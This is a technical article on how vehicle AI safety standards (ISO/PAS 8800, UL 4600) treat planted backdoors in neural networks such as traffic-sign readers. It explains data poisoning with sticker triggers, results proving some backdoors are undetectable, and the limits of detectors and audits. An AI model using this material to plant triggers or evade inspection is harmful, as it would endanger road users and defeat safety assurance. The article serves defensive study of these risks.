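# How ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and EASA guidance treat faults that testing cannot reveal

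## Planted faults and the three documents

A learned component, such as the neural network that reads road signs for an automated car, gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Whoever controls the training can give the component a planted fault, which is harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen input pattern, the trigger, appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor or a trojan. Most later work starts from an example in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers trained a network on pictures of US street signs and mixed in doctored pictures with false labels, so that the network learned to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

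In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer sends a network's design to an outside trainer, gets the trained network back, and accepts it if its accuracy on pictures the trainer has never seen reaches an agreed target. The sabotaged sign reader passes that check. Some of the damage also remained after Gu and colleagues retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, and the new network did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture. Other researchers have since measured similar attacks on driving perception.

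To plant a fault, an attacker chooses a trigger and then trains the network to respond wrongly to it. The trigger can therefore be something ordinary enough to go unnoticed. In the better-known adversarial example, someone alters an input so that an honestly trained network gets it wrong, which limits the attacker to weaknesses the network already has.

### What a million clean tests prove

If a network confuses 30 and 80 speed limit signs in the rain, testing will sooner or later reveal it. Rarer accidental faults, such as a misreading that occurs only when a sign is half covered in snow with low sun behind it, will eventually appear with enough driving. A planted fault may never appear, however long testing continues, because the tester does not know the trigger and ordinary roads do not contain it.

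Suppose each test input makes the component fail with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of passing n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million tests with no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the component fails on at most three inputs in a million.

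The claim requires the trials to be independent, which a thousand consecutive video frames of one stop sign are not. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. For accidental faults, engineers can work on this second condition by collecting test data that look more like the roads the car will use. For a planted fault, the condition fails altogether. Suppose that one test picture in a trillion contains the trigger, and that the network misreads every sign that carries it. Leaving ordinary errors aside, the true failure rate on test inputs is then one in a trillion. The bound of three in a million is therefore correct, even though the network misreads the attacker's sign every time.

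A million clean test results are certain if the network has no fault, and they have a probability of 0.999999 if it has the planted one. Because the results are about equally likely either way, they should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether the fault is present. The table compares three faults, using rates invented for illustration.

| Fault in the sign reader | Share of test inputs that set it off | Chance that a million tests reveal it | Frequency in service |
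|---|---|---|---|
| Common, accidental | 1 in 1,000 | practically 100% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Rare, accidental | 1 in 10 million | about 10% | about 1 in 10 million |
| Planted | 1 in a trillion | about 0.0001% | as often as the attacker shows the trigger |

A 95% chance of catching the rare accidental fault would take thirty million tests, and the same chance of catching the planted one would take three trillion. But the last column matters more than the number of tests. If the tests resemble the road, an accidental fault that escapes a long test campaign will also be rare on the road, so testing limits the risk even when it doesn't find the fault. With a planted fault, the attacker controls how often it occurs in service, and can put the sticker on one busy junction and leave it there.

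Testing with altered signs helps only against triggers that resemble something the tester thought of. Adding ten thousand pictures of signs with tape, dirt and graffiti to any test set would be sensible, and might well catch a yellow square sticker. But a trigger can also be a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, or a property that many different inputs share.

### What inspection can and cannot find

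A buyer who has a network's weights, the numbers set by training, can examine them as well as test the network on pictures. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases even this is not enough to detect a planted backdoor. Their first construction works on any model. It makes the model respond to a digital signature, a cryptographic stamp that only the holder of a secret key can produce, hidden in small changes to the input. If the signature scheme is secure, it is computationally infeasible for a tester who can query the model but not read it to find even one input on which the sabotaged and original models differ. Their second construction also holds against someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random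 numbers it uses. No efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honestly trained network unless it can also solve problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. For one type of model (Random Fourier Features), these are lattice problems. For simple networks with a single hidden layer, the problem is finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

The theorem is therefore conditional, and the part about weights does not cover the deep networks that read road signs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies a further limit. In the lattice-based construction, someone without the secret key can produce manipulated inputs at least as strong as those the key allows. The 2022 work still established that, as long as the cryptography holds, no general-purpose scanner can be guaranteed to find every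 planted fault in an arbitrary model from an arbitrary supplier.

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk. They also looked at ways to disarm a fault without finding it. The customer can demand a proof that the supplier ran the training correctly, including its use of random numbers. That works when the supplier only rents out computing power, but much less well when the customer is paying for the supplier's expertise. Further training by the customer might disrupt the fault, but the signature-based version survives it. Adding random noise to each input before it reaches the network can also help if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes, though an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it.

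Work from 2026 brings the theory closer to realistic networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim to prove that backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers can be undetectable. Their experiments include traffic signs, and they report that three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the proof compares the sabotaged network with a clean one that has artificial noise added, which ordinary training does not produce. This gap matters because an inspector wants to know whether a delivered network looks like an honestly trained one, and the proof makes a slightly different comparison.

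Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a narrower class of networks. Their sabotaged deep networks are statistically close to untampered ones, so even an inspector with all the weights and unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The proof covers only networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input, whose remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are. Unlike the stop-sign sticker, the planted fault lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. This could make a detector overlook something, but it does not by itself make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

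Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a contrasting result for attackers who can only mislabel training examples. If a training procedure can teach a network the trigger from labelled examples, a defender can run the same procedure on a comparable set to produce a recogniser for the trigger. A trigger too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. However, the defender needs as many labelled examples of triggered inputs as the attacker used, and Kaneko expects these to come from adversarial testing or from analysis after an incident. Before the first incident, the owner of a sabotaged sign reader may not have any. The result also covers only reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists.

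Theoretical results tell us little about how well ordinary detectors find ordinary sabotage. The main evidence comes from a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA paid several teams to build detectors and had them tested on collections of clean and sabotaged models that the teams could not see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods on which the teams converged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the network's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison, but the signs of tampering are weaker in larger networks. Trigger inversion searches backwards for an input change that would produce the suspected misbehaviour. It takes far more computing time and was arguably the more successful method.

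Both methods have trouble outside the conditions their builders tuned them for. Detectors tended to overfit to the models they were trained on, and many reacted strongly to routine changes such as a different learning rate. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues also found that networks nobody had tampered with pick up "natural" trojans, shortcuts such as linking cows with grass, which set off false alarms and could be exploited by an attacker. When a detector does find a planted fault, nobody can yet remove it and be sure that nothing remains.

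One experiment in the programme tested whether detectors built to find faults that fire almost every time also work on models whose triggers are less reliable. On question-answering models, the detectors did only slightly worse. On large language models, the four best detectors had separated clean from sabotaged models perfectly in the original test, but with the weaker triggers the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. The second test had only 12 models, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

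In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study networks that find pedestrians and vehicles in camera pictures. They tested triggers that affect a whole scene, for instance by making the network miss every object in it. An earlier scanner based on trigger inversion classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50% on a set in which half the models were sabotaged. A second scanner, which works only on some network designs, had an accuracy of 50% to 89%. Their own method needs no guess about the trigger. It runs the network on clean pictures, counts how often each class of object appears among the raw candidate detections, and compares the counts with the class frequencies in the training data. Sabotaged training shifts these counts even when the pictures contain no trigger.

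The new method averaged 96.99% accuracy across 288 models. This is a best case, because Wang and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest accuracy on those same models. On 360 further models with other attacks and designs, it scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacks also came from papers published in 2022 and 2024, so their designers were not trying to evade this check. A buyer who wants to use the method would also need the training-data statistics, and would probably have to get them from the supplier, who may be the party suspected of planting the fault.

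On this evidence, a scan is worth running because it will catch some planted faults, especially those that resemble faults the scanner's builders have seen. But a clean result cannot support a claim that the component has no planted faults.

### The documents and their vocabulary

Engineers who have to show that a vehicle or aircraft is safe present evidence beyond test counts. Three documents set out what that evidence should be when part of the system is a learned component.

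The first document is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in December 2024 and has already marked it for revision. It applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. As a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), it needed less consensus than a full international standard, and it binds a carmaker only where a law or a contract refers to it. Its scope statement lists outputs that are not good enough for the task, systematic errors and random hardware errors as sources of dangerous behaviour, but does not list sabotage.

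UL 4600 is an American standard published by UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit standards body. It is also voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision or any expectation that a person will step in. The standard prescribes the topics a developer must address but leaves judgment of the product to others. In an overview from the standard's early years, UL explained that it sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. According to the same overview, the standard requires security but leaves the details out of scope, and planted faults fall among those details.

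The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the EU. Its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) gives guidance for two levels of machine-learning application: systems that enhance what a person can do, and systems that take decisions themselves under human oversight. The paper is not legally binding, but it describes what EASA expects from companies seeking approval for a learned component. Much of it concerns learning assurance, EASA's term for the planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training process.

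UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term "assurance argument". For the sign reader, the top claim might be that the car obeys stop signs. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the network recognises stop signs in rain and at dusk, each with test results attached. The argument will also include a claim that the test pictures represent what the car will meet, and a planted fault makes that claim false without changing any of the evidence for it.

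The "specified environment" is called the operational design domain (ODD). It is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, such as road type, weather and speed. An ODD might include motorways in daylight below 100 km/h and exclude snow. Excluding conditions in which the component is weak or untested narrows the range of inputs that the safety case has to cover. But a stop sign with a small sticker on it, on a dry road at noon, would normally fall inside the ODD.

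Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures have been taken. Engineers usually express risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how bad it is. For accidental faults, a bound such as 3/n can give a rough estimate of how often. For a planted fault, the frequency depends on two things that road tests don't measure: how likely it is that someone tampered with the training, and how often that person would choose to show the trigger.

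## ISO/PAS 8800: residual errors and the assurance argument

ISO/PAS 8800 says in its introduction that vehicles use AI in too many ways, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements for "an acceptably low level of residual risk" in a learned component. Each project therefore has to write its own assurance argument. ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles for building that argument and measures to reduce risk during design and in service. Engineers working on the whole vehicle do the hazard analysis. For example, they decide how dangerous a missed stop sign would be and set a requirement for the team that builds the sign reader.

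ISO sells the full 172-page text for 227 Swiss francs. Anyone can read the introduction and table of contents, and ISO's August 2024 draft has fuller headings for the annexes. Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, is the best public account of the requirements. It restates many of the mandatory provisions and applies them to a traffic-sign reader. Hawkins researches safety cases at the University of York and belongs to the British committee that mirrors the ISO one. His example leaves out the requirements on assurance arguments (clause 8), operation (clause 14) and tools (clause 15), and only the headings of those clauses are available outside the paid edition.

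### Where a planted fault fits

ISO's scope statement lists three sources of unsafe behaviour. An output insufficiency is an answer that is not good enough even though nothing has broken, such as when the network misses signs in fog. A systematic error comes from a mistake in design or development, such as swapping the red and blue channels of the camera image, and recurs under the same conditions. A random hardware error could be a flipped bit in the memory that stores the network's weights.

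ISO/PAS 8800 addresses malfunctions by extending ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, which covers hardware and software failures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that ISO 26262 was not designed for the performance limits of AI. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses those limits by extending ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built and still cause harm.

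Clause 6.7 contains a causal model of how errors arise. Its headings refer to a chain of cause and effect, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes such a chain. Limits in the training data or in the model's design cause an insufficiency in the trained model. A particular input, the "triggering condition", exposes the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. A later processing step may still catch the wrong output before it does harm.

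A planted fault follows the same path. The yellow sticker is the triggering condition, the learned link between sticker and speed limit is the weakness in the model, and the doctored pictures are the root cause of that weakness. The fault is also systematic, because every car with the same weights has it. An engineer could therefore classify it using the existing categories.

The difficulty is that engineers normally use the model to look for what is missing from the data. When a network misses signs in fog, for example, they add foggy pictures. A sabotaged data set has something extra in it, which the network has learned correctly, and adding more pictures of ordinary signs would not necessarily weaken the link to the sticker. Engineers also estimate how often a triggering condition occurs on the road, but in this case the attacker decides how often.

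### Known and unknown scenarios

The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) requires that no hazard connected with a vehicle function leave an unreasonable risk, whether the hazard comes from a failure or an insufficiency. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves safely in them. The examples below apply this to the sign reader.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
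|---|---|---|
| Safe | A clean stop sign in daylight, which the network reads correctly in tests | A sign on an unusual bracket that nobody tested and the network would read correctly |
| Unsafe | A sign in thick fog, which the network misses in tests | A sign half covered in snow with low sun behind it, which nobody has tried |

Developers use analysis, simulation and test driving to find unknown unsafe scenarios. Once they know about one, they can improve the network, add a backup, or exclude the conditions from the operational design domain. They aren't expected to find every such scenario, but they aim, with reasonable effort, to shrink the unknown set until they can argue that the risk left in it is acceptably low.

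This aim is sensible for accidental faults, since scenarios that stay hidden through months of representative driving are probably rare. With a planted fault, testing may stop finding new dangerous scenarios, as planned, while the sticker scenario stays in the unknown unsafe area. The developers may even believe it is a known safe scenario, because they tested signs with other stickers and the network read them all correctly.

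ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, so engineers who follow it as written have a formal reason not to look for sabotage. Yet a planted fault fits the "unknown unsafe" label.

### Targets, evidence and doubt

Clause 8 has headings on categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the finished argument. Hawkins shows where a quantitative target might come from. The vehicle's engineers first decide how many missed stop signs they can accept per 1,000 miles, then work out how many video frames the car needs to recognise a sign and how much distance it needs to brake. This leads to a requirement that the network detect stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Hawkins then converts this and two further requirements, on false detections and on the sign's position, into a minimum mean average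 precision of 0.90. This metric combines how well the network finds, classifies and locates objects.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that existing standards do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but can ask the driver to take over.

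A planted fault is a problem even when the target is right. Hawkins's requirement relies on the car seeing each sign in many frames, so that a few misread frames do little harm. But a sticker that triggers the fault stays on its sign in every frame. A network that reads nineteen signs perfectly and misreads the twentieth in every frame from 80 metres to zero can still score 95%.

Fleet averages can mislead in a similar way. In an invented example, 100,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles a year, and the target allows one missed stop sign per million miles, so the fleet may miss 1,000 signs a year. If someone puts a trigger on a sign that 200 of these cars pass each day, the cars would miss it 73,000 times a year. If the developers estimate the chance of such an attack at 1%, the expected number of misses is 730, which is within the target. But the actual number from this cause would be either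 zero or 73,000, which is 73 times the permitted total. An expected value can still help a company decide how much to spend on protection, but it is a poor basis for claiming that this particular network is safe.

A qualitative argument could deal with the question more directly. The example argument in Annex B of the 2024 draft includes "assurance claim points", which mark where developers should justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. One could be attached to the claim that the test results represent the network's behaviour on the road. The developers would then have to explain why they believe that nobody tampered with the training, and a reviewer could reject a bare assertion. This use of the technique is an inference from the draft's headings, which do not mention tampering.

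### Checking the data

ISO/PAS 8800 devotes about six pages to the dataset safety analysis in clause 11.4.3, more than to any other step in the dataset lifecycle. As Hawkins restates the requirement, developers must identify possible insufficiencies in the dataset and their root causes, determine whether these insufficiencies could violate a safety requirement, and then specify countermeasures. This wording doesn't limit root causes to accidents, so a team could treat deliberate mislabelling as a root cause.

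Hawkins's own example deals with accidental problems in the data. The dataset has about 52,000 pictures from German roads and must meet requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The developers remove signs that do not exist in Britain, merge rare classes, and add synthetic rain because the cameras recorded too little of it. They also train the people who draw boxes around the signs and check a random sample of the boxes.

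This kind of check would catch some crude sabotage. Suppose an attacker has put stickers on 100 of the 52,000 pictures and changed their labels. If reviewers compare the label with the sign in 500 random pictures, they have about a 62% chance of seeing at least one altered picture. With 2,000 pictures, the chance rises to 98%. A reviewer who finds a stop sign labelled as a speed limit must still suspect tampering rather than just a typing error. These odds don't apply if the attacker leaves the labels correct and alters the pictures too subtly for a person to notice.

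A fault could also enter the sign reader through its starting weights, and no sample of pictures can cover that possibility. To save time and computation, Hawkins's developers start from the weights of a network that an autonomous truck used earlier, and train it further on the new data. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the driving conditions. But the truck network may contain a planted fault, and such faults can survive retraining, as Gu and colleagues found when they adapted their sabotaged sign reader to Swedish signs. The developers train many candidate networks and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false detections. If all the candidates started from the truck's weights, they could all have the same fault. Hawkins does not discuss where the truck's developers got their data or who had access to the weights.

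Reusing weights is normal practice, and the 2024 draft lists transfer learning among its "training safety measures". A network that starts from well-tested weights may perform better than one trained from scratch. But the assurance argument for the new car then depends on a training process that ended before the project began.

### Limits of verification

In Hawkins's account, developers must verify the AI system to provide evidence of "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". This requirement comes close to describing the problem, because a network that changes its answer when a particular sticker is present has unintended functionality, at least from the buyer's point of view.

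The required methods for choosing test cases come from conventional software and have trouble supplying that evidence. One method groups inputs that the system should treat alike and tests a few examples from each group. A tester might group all lightly damaged stop signs together. A planted fault can make the system respond differently to one of those signs, and the tester has no reason to pick that one. Boundary analysis tests extremes, such as the heaviest rain in the specification, but a trigger can appear in perfect weather. Error guessing relies on knowledge of past failures, so it could include known backdoor triggers. It has the best chance of these methods of finding a planted fault, but it is limited to what the tester can imagine.

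ISO/PAS 8800 devotes about a page of clause 12.4 to the special challenges of verifying machine learning. The heading alone does not show whether these challenges include hidden triggers.

Hawkins includes independent testing, in which people outside the development team assemble the verification data and add hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. This makes it harder for a dishonest developer to influence the test set, but the new pictures will contain a secret trigger only by luck. The developers also use DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal proof, to measure how much haze it takes to push the network's score below 0.90. The selected model passes up to a haze level of 0.5. This is strong evidence about haze, because the tester knows which change to apply to the picture, but it does not cover a trigger the tester doesn't know about, such as a sticker.

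### Training software

Clause 15 has separate headings for confidence in AI development frameworks (the software libraries that carry out training) and confidence in other tools. The framework normally supplies the random numbers used in training, and the attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction tampers only with those numbers. Someone who controls the framework could therefore sabotage a network without changing any training images, at least for the types of model the proof covers.

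Under ISO 26262, engineers already assess ordinary tools by asking whether a malfunction could introduce an error or hide one, and how likely they are to notice. The less likely they are to notice, the more evidence they need that the tool works properly. If they applied this method to sabotage, training software would fall into the most demanding category, because later tests would probably not reveal what it had done. The evidence engineers usually collect, such as a record of reliable use or test results, does little to rule out a tool that misbehaves only for one customer. They would need to know who built the software, whether the copy they run matches the published version, and who could have changed it.

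ISO gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. This affects Hawkins's example, in which developers use a generative model to add glare and rain to their pictures, then check random samples of the output for relevance and accuracy. The samples might look fine even if someone had tampered with the model so that it occasionally added a faint pattern.

### Operation and re-approval

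Clause 14 deals with the assurance argument after the car is on sale. Its headings cover periodic re-evaluation of the argument, technical safety measures during operation, field data collection, evaluation of risks found in the field, and countermeasures. Countermeasures can involve retraining the network, revalidating it, getting it reapproved, and sending it back to the cars.

This can work well against accidental faults. For example, if cars report near misses in an unfamiliar kind of tunnel, engineers can add pictures of such tunnels to the training data before many people have driven through one. A planted fault may produce no evidence until the attacker triggers it. Even then, the car may not register an error, because a network that confidently reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign records a normal detection. The manufacturer would need some other signal, such as a crash or a map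 that shows a stop sign at the junction.

Once the manufacturer has that signal, it could prevent most of the harm from a trigger that stays in place by responding quickly. In the fleet example, withdrawing the network after a week would limit the misses to 1,400, about 2% of the yearly total. But an attacker who wants a single crash may get it on the first day, so field monitoring reduces the risk of repeated accidents far more than the risk of a first one.

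Given Reese and colleagues' findings, the manufacturer cannot count on retraining to remove the fault. Engineers who start again from the same weights or doctored data may send the fault back to the cars in an update that has passed every test. It would be safer to replace the suspect weights or data, which requires the manufacturer to know where each dataset and set of weights came from.

Such records would also make periodic re-evaluation more useful. Suppose a data supplier discovers, two years after a car goes on sale, that an intruder had access to its labelling system. A manufacturer that can trace the supplier's pictures to a particular network could replace that network before anyone shows it the trigger. Of everything under clause 14, re-evaluation in response to outside information has the best chance of preventing the first accident, but it works only if the supplier finds and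 reports the intrusion.

### The division between safety and security

ISO's scope statement, introduction and table of contents do not mention data poisoning, which is tampering with training data in a way that can plant a fault. No heading refers to backdoors, adversarial attacks or cybersecurity. The closest heading is about preventing "misuse" in the field, which concerns how people use the car. Hawkins does not mention poisoning either.

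An informal UN working group on AI in vehicles is preparing a catalogue of risks, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the drafts. The April 2026 draft lists 23 risks, including data poisoning, and refers to ISO/PAS 8800 and other frameworks for ways to manage them. This does not establish whether ISO/PAS 8800 addresses poisoning specifically. The group's experts may have found a passage on it in the full text, or they may have matched the risk to general provisions on data quality. Finding out would require reading the paid edition.

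Specialists treat poisoning as a security matter. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) discusses backdoors under security risks, and names poisoning as a possible attack on object detection and on the networks that predict battery health. It presents ISO/PAS 8800 separately, under safety standards, as a supplement to ISO 26262. Wooderson and Ward lead the cybersecurity and functional-safety work at HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle-engineering company, so the separation probably reflects how the industry organises itself.

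The corresponding security standard, ISO/SAE 21434 (*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, 2021), covers a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning, without prescribing particular technologies. Engineers list what they need to protect, work out how someone could attack it, and assess each attack by both its feasibility and the damage it could do. For the sign reader, they might list the training pictures, the weights and the computer that runs the training. They could then restrict who can change each one and record every change.

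There is a good case for leaving planted faults to this process. Safety engineers estimate how often something goes wrong, while security analysts estimate how much time, skill and access an attacker would need, which can be useful before any attack has occurred. Security staff are also responsible for the measures that keep a saboteur away from the data, such as access controls and background checks. Cybersecurity also has legal force that ISO/PAS 8800 lacks. As Wooderson and colleagues note, UN Regulation 155 has made it part of vehicle approval in the EU, Japan and South Korea. A second set of security requirements in a safety document could duplicate or contradict the first.

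The division works less well when the attack happens early and its effects appear late. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) contrasts conventional vehicle security, which guards against threats such as injected code and network intrusion, with AI security, which must also protect data and models. A team that concentrates on the conventional threats may guard against changes to the sign reader in the finished car, for instance by attaching a digital signature to the weights and having the car refuse any file that does not match. The signature proves only that nobody has changed the weights since the supplier signed them, so the car will still accept a network that was sabotaged before signing.

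Each team can then assume the other has dealt with the problem. The security team sees a network that passed safety validation, and the safety team leaves tampering to security. ISO 26262 requires communication between the two disciplines, which should help. But ISO/PAS 8800's table of how it relates to other publications leaves out ISO/SAE 21434, and the public parts of the document contain no instruction to bring the security findings into the assurance argument.

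Both teams may also lack access to the place where the fault would arise. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines a related difficulty with language models in cars, distinguishing the upstream assurance that the model's provider has to carry out from the downstream assurance by the engineers who build the model into a vehicle. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for language models. The truck's network weights in Hawkins's example raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. The carmaker can test the network and add other safeguards, but only the truck's developers know how they trained it.

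New guidance may narrow the gap. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes two projects that build on ISO/SAE 21434. The first covers cybersecurity assurance levels and attack feasibility, and he expected it to be published in early 2026. The second covers security verification and validation. Neither title refers to training data. The scope of a draft European standard, given in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, explicitly includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. The draft is for "high-risk" systems, the category that carries most of the duties under the EU's AI Act, but the Act largely leaves approved road vehicles to their own sector's rules. A carmaker could still adopt the draft standard voluntarily.

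The simplest remedy would be to add a claim to the assurance argument that nobody tampered with the data, the initial weights or the training software, supported by evidence from the security team. That evidence could include access records and, where the supplier only rents out computing power, the proof of correct training that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed. This would lower the chance that a planted fault gets into the car, which the other measures in ISO/PAS 8800 do little to reduce. The size of the reduction would depend on the supplier, and the public parts of the document give no method for estimating it.

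### Revision and ISO/TS 5083

ISO/PAS 8800 also has a companion for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025. ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. ISO/TS 5083 was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, so readers cannot tell from ISO/PAS 8800 whether the published annex deals with sabotage.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. ISO had planned to replace it with a specification in several parts, but the catalogue now lists the first two parts as abandoned. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two new projects as full International Standards instead. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. Further parts may cover particular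 methods, such as machine learning.

The scope of the new series refers to unsafe behaviour "due to AI errors" and no longer lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The definition in Part 1, which the committee has only begun to write, will determine whether a network makes an AI error when it behaves as a saboteur trained it to.

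## UL 4600: what a safety case must say about unknowns

Like ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 leaves it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is much more specific about what a developer must discuss before claiming that a vehicle is safe. Most of the document is a list of requirements, each followed by "prompt elements", topics to consider when writing the safety case. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, an article on the 2020 first edition, gives the examples of lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Each prompt is graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended.

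Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the standard's lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering that developers need to address only the prompts that matter for their vehicle. They can also choose their own methods. They must keep a hazard log, for instance, but UL accepts any reasonable way of listing the hazards.

The American National Standards Institute's web shop lists the third edition of UL 4600, dated 17 March 2023, as the most recent. The full text is free to browse online, as Koopman (2025) pointed out in the mailing-list discussion *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*.

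### Prompts as a defence against unknowns

A hazard that one team has never considered may be familiar to another, so a shared list turns some unknown unknowns into known ones. But in the standard's scope statement, UL (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and expects design teams to add prompts that suit their own vehicle and operational design domain (ODD).

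A prompt can help with planted faults, because a team that has never heard of backdoors cannot address them in its safety case. Once a prompt or a colleague raises the possibility, the team knows that somebody could have tampered with the training, even though it doesn't know whether anybody did or what the trigger would be. It can then collect evidence about who had access to the data, which is easier than searching for the trigger.

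UL 4600 also prevents developers from avoiding a difficult topic by excluding it from the operational design domain (ODD). In the standard's example, a developer may exclude snow but must still argue that a vehicle caught in an unforecast snowfall can end its trip by stopping in its lane, and that this will happen rarely enough for the extra risk to be acceptable. By the same reasoning, a developer who excluded altered road signs would have to explain what the car does when it meets one. The car would first have to detect the alteration, and a network sabotaged to misread the sign would not help it do so.

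The standard is less demanding about the evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) takes an example from the voting draft, UL (2019), which is nearly identical to the first edition. A developer who claims that the vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well must state at least how often the system misses an object that is there and how often it reports one that isn't, but has some freedom in how to produce these figures. Both are averages over the test data, so a fault triggered by one rare sticker would hardly change either.

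### Who checks the argument

UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, but the assessor can be an employee of the developer. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that he would encourage companies to use an outside firm. A company that conforms gets no special certificate and need not tell anyone.

Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes the independent assessor's job as mainly an audit of whether the safety case is complete and traceable, meaning that a reader can follow each claim to its evidence. Experts within the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment. This division is sensible for accidental faults because the team knows the system best. But if someone on the team planted the fault, that person may be among the technical reviewers.

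An auditor who checks for completeness could still notice that a safety case lacks an argument about tampering, and ask for one. Finding the tampering itself is much harder. Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* describes a voluntary outside review of Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas. Edge Case, an engineering firm, spent three months comparing Aurora's safety case with UL 4600 and other guidance. It examined the overall structure and a representative sample of the evidence, and concluded that the case was well structured and actively maintained. (Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Aurora said he had no influence on the findings.) Such a sample can show whether the evidence generally supports the claims, but it would reveal a doctored batch of training pictures only if it included that batch and the reviewers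 recognised the problem.

Other companies draw on UL 4600 without seeking formal conformance. UL Standards & Engagement says companies may use it as guidance rather than a certification programme, and notes that Waymo and Aurora both refer to it in their published safety documents.

### Data, tools, suppliers and security

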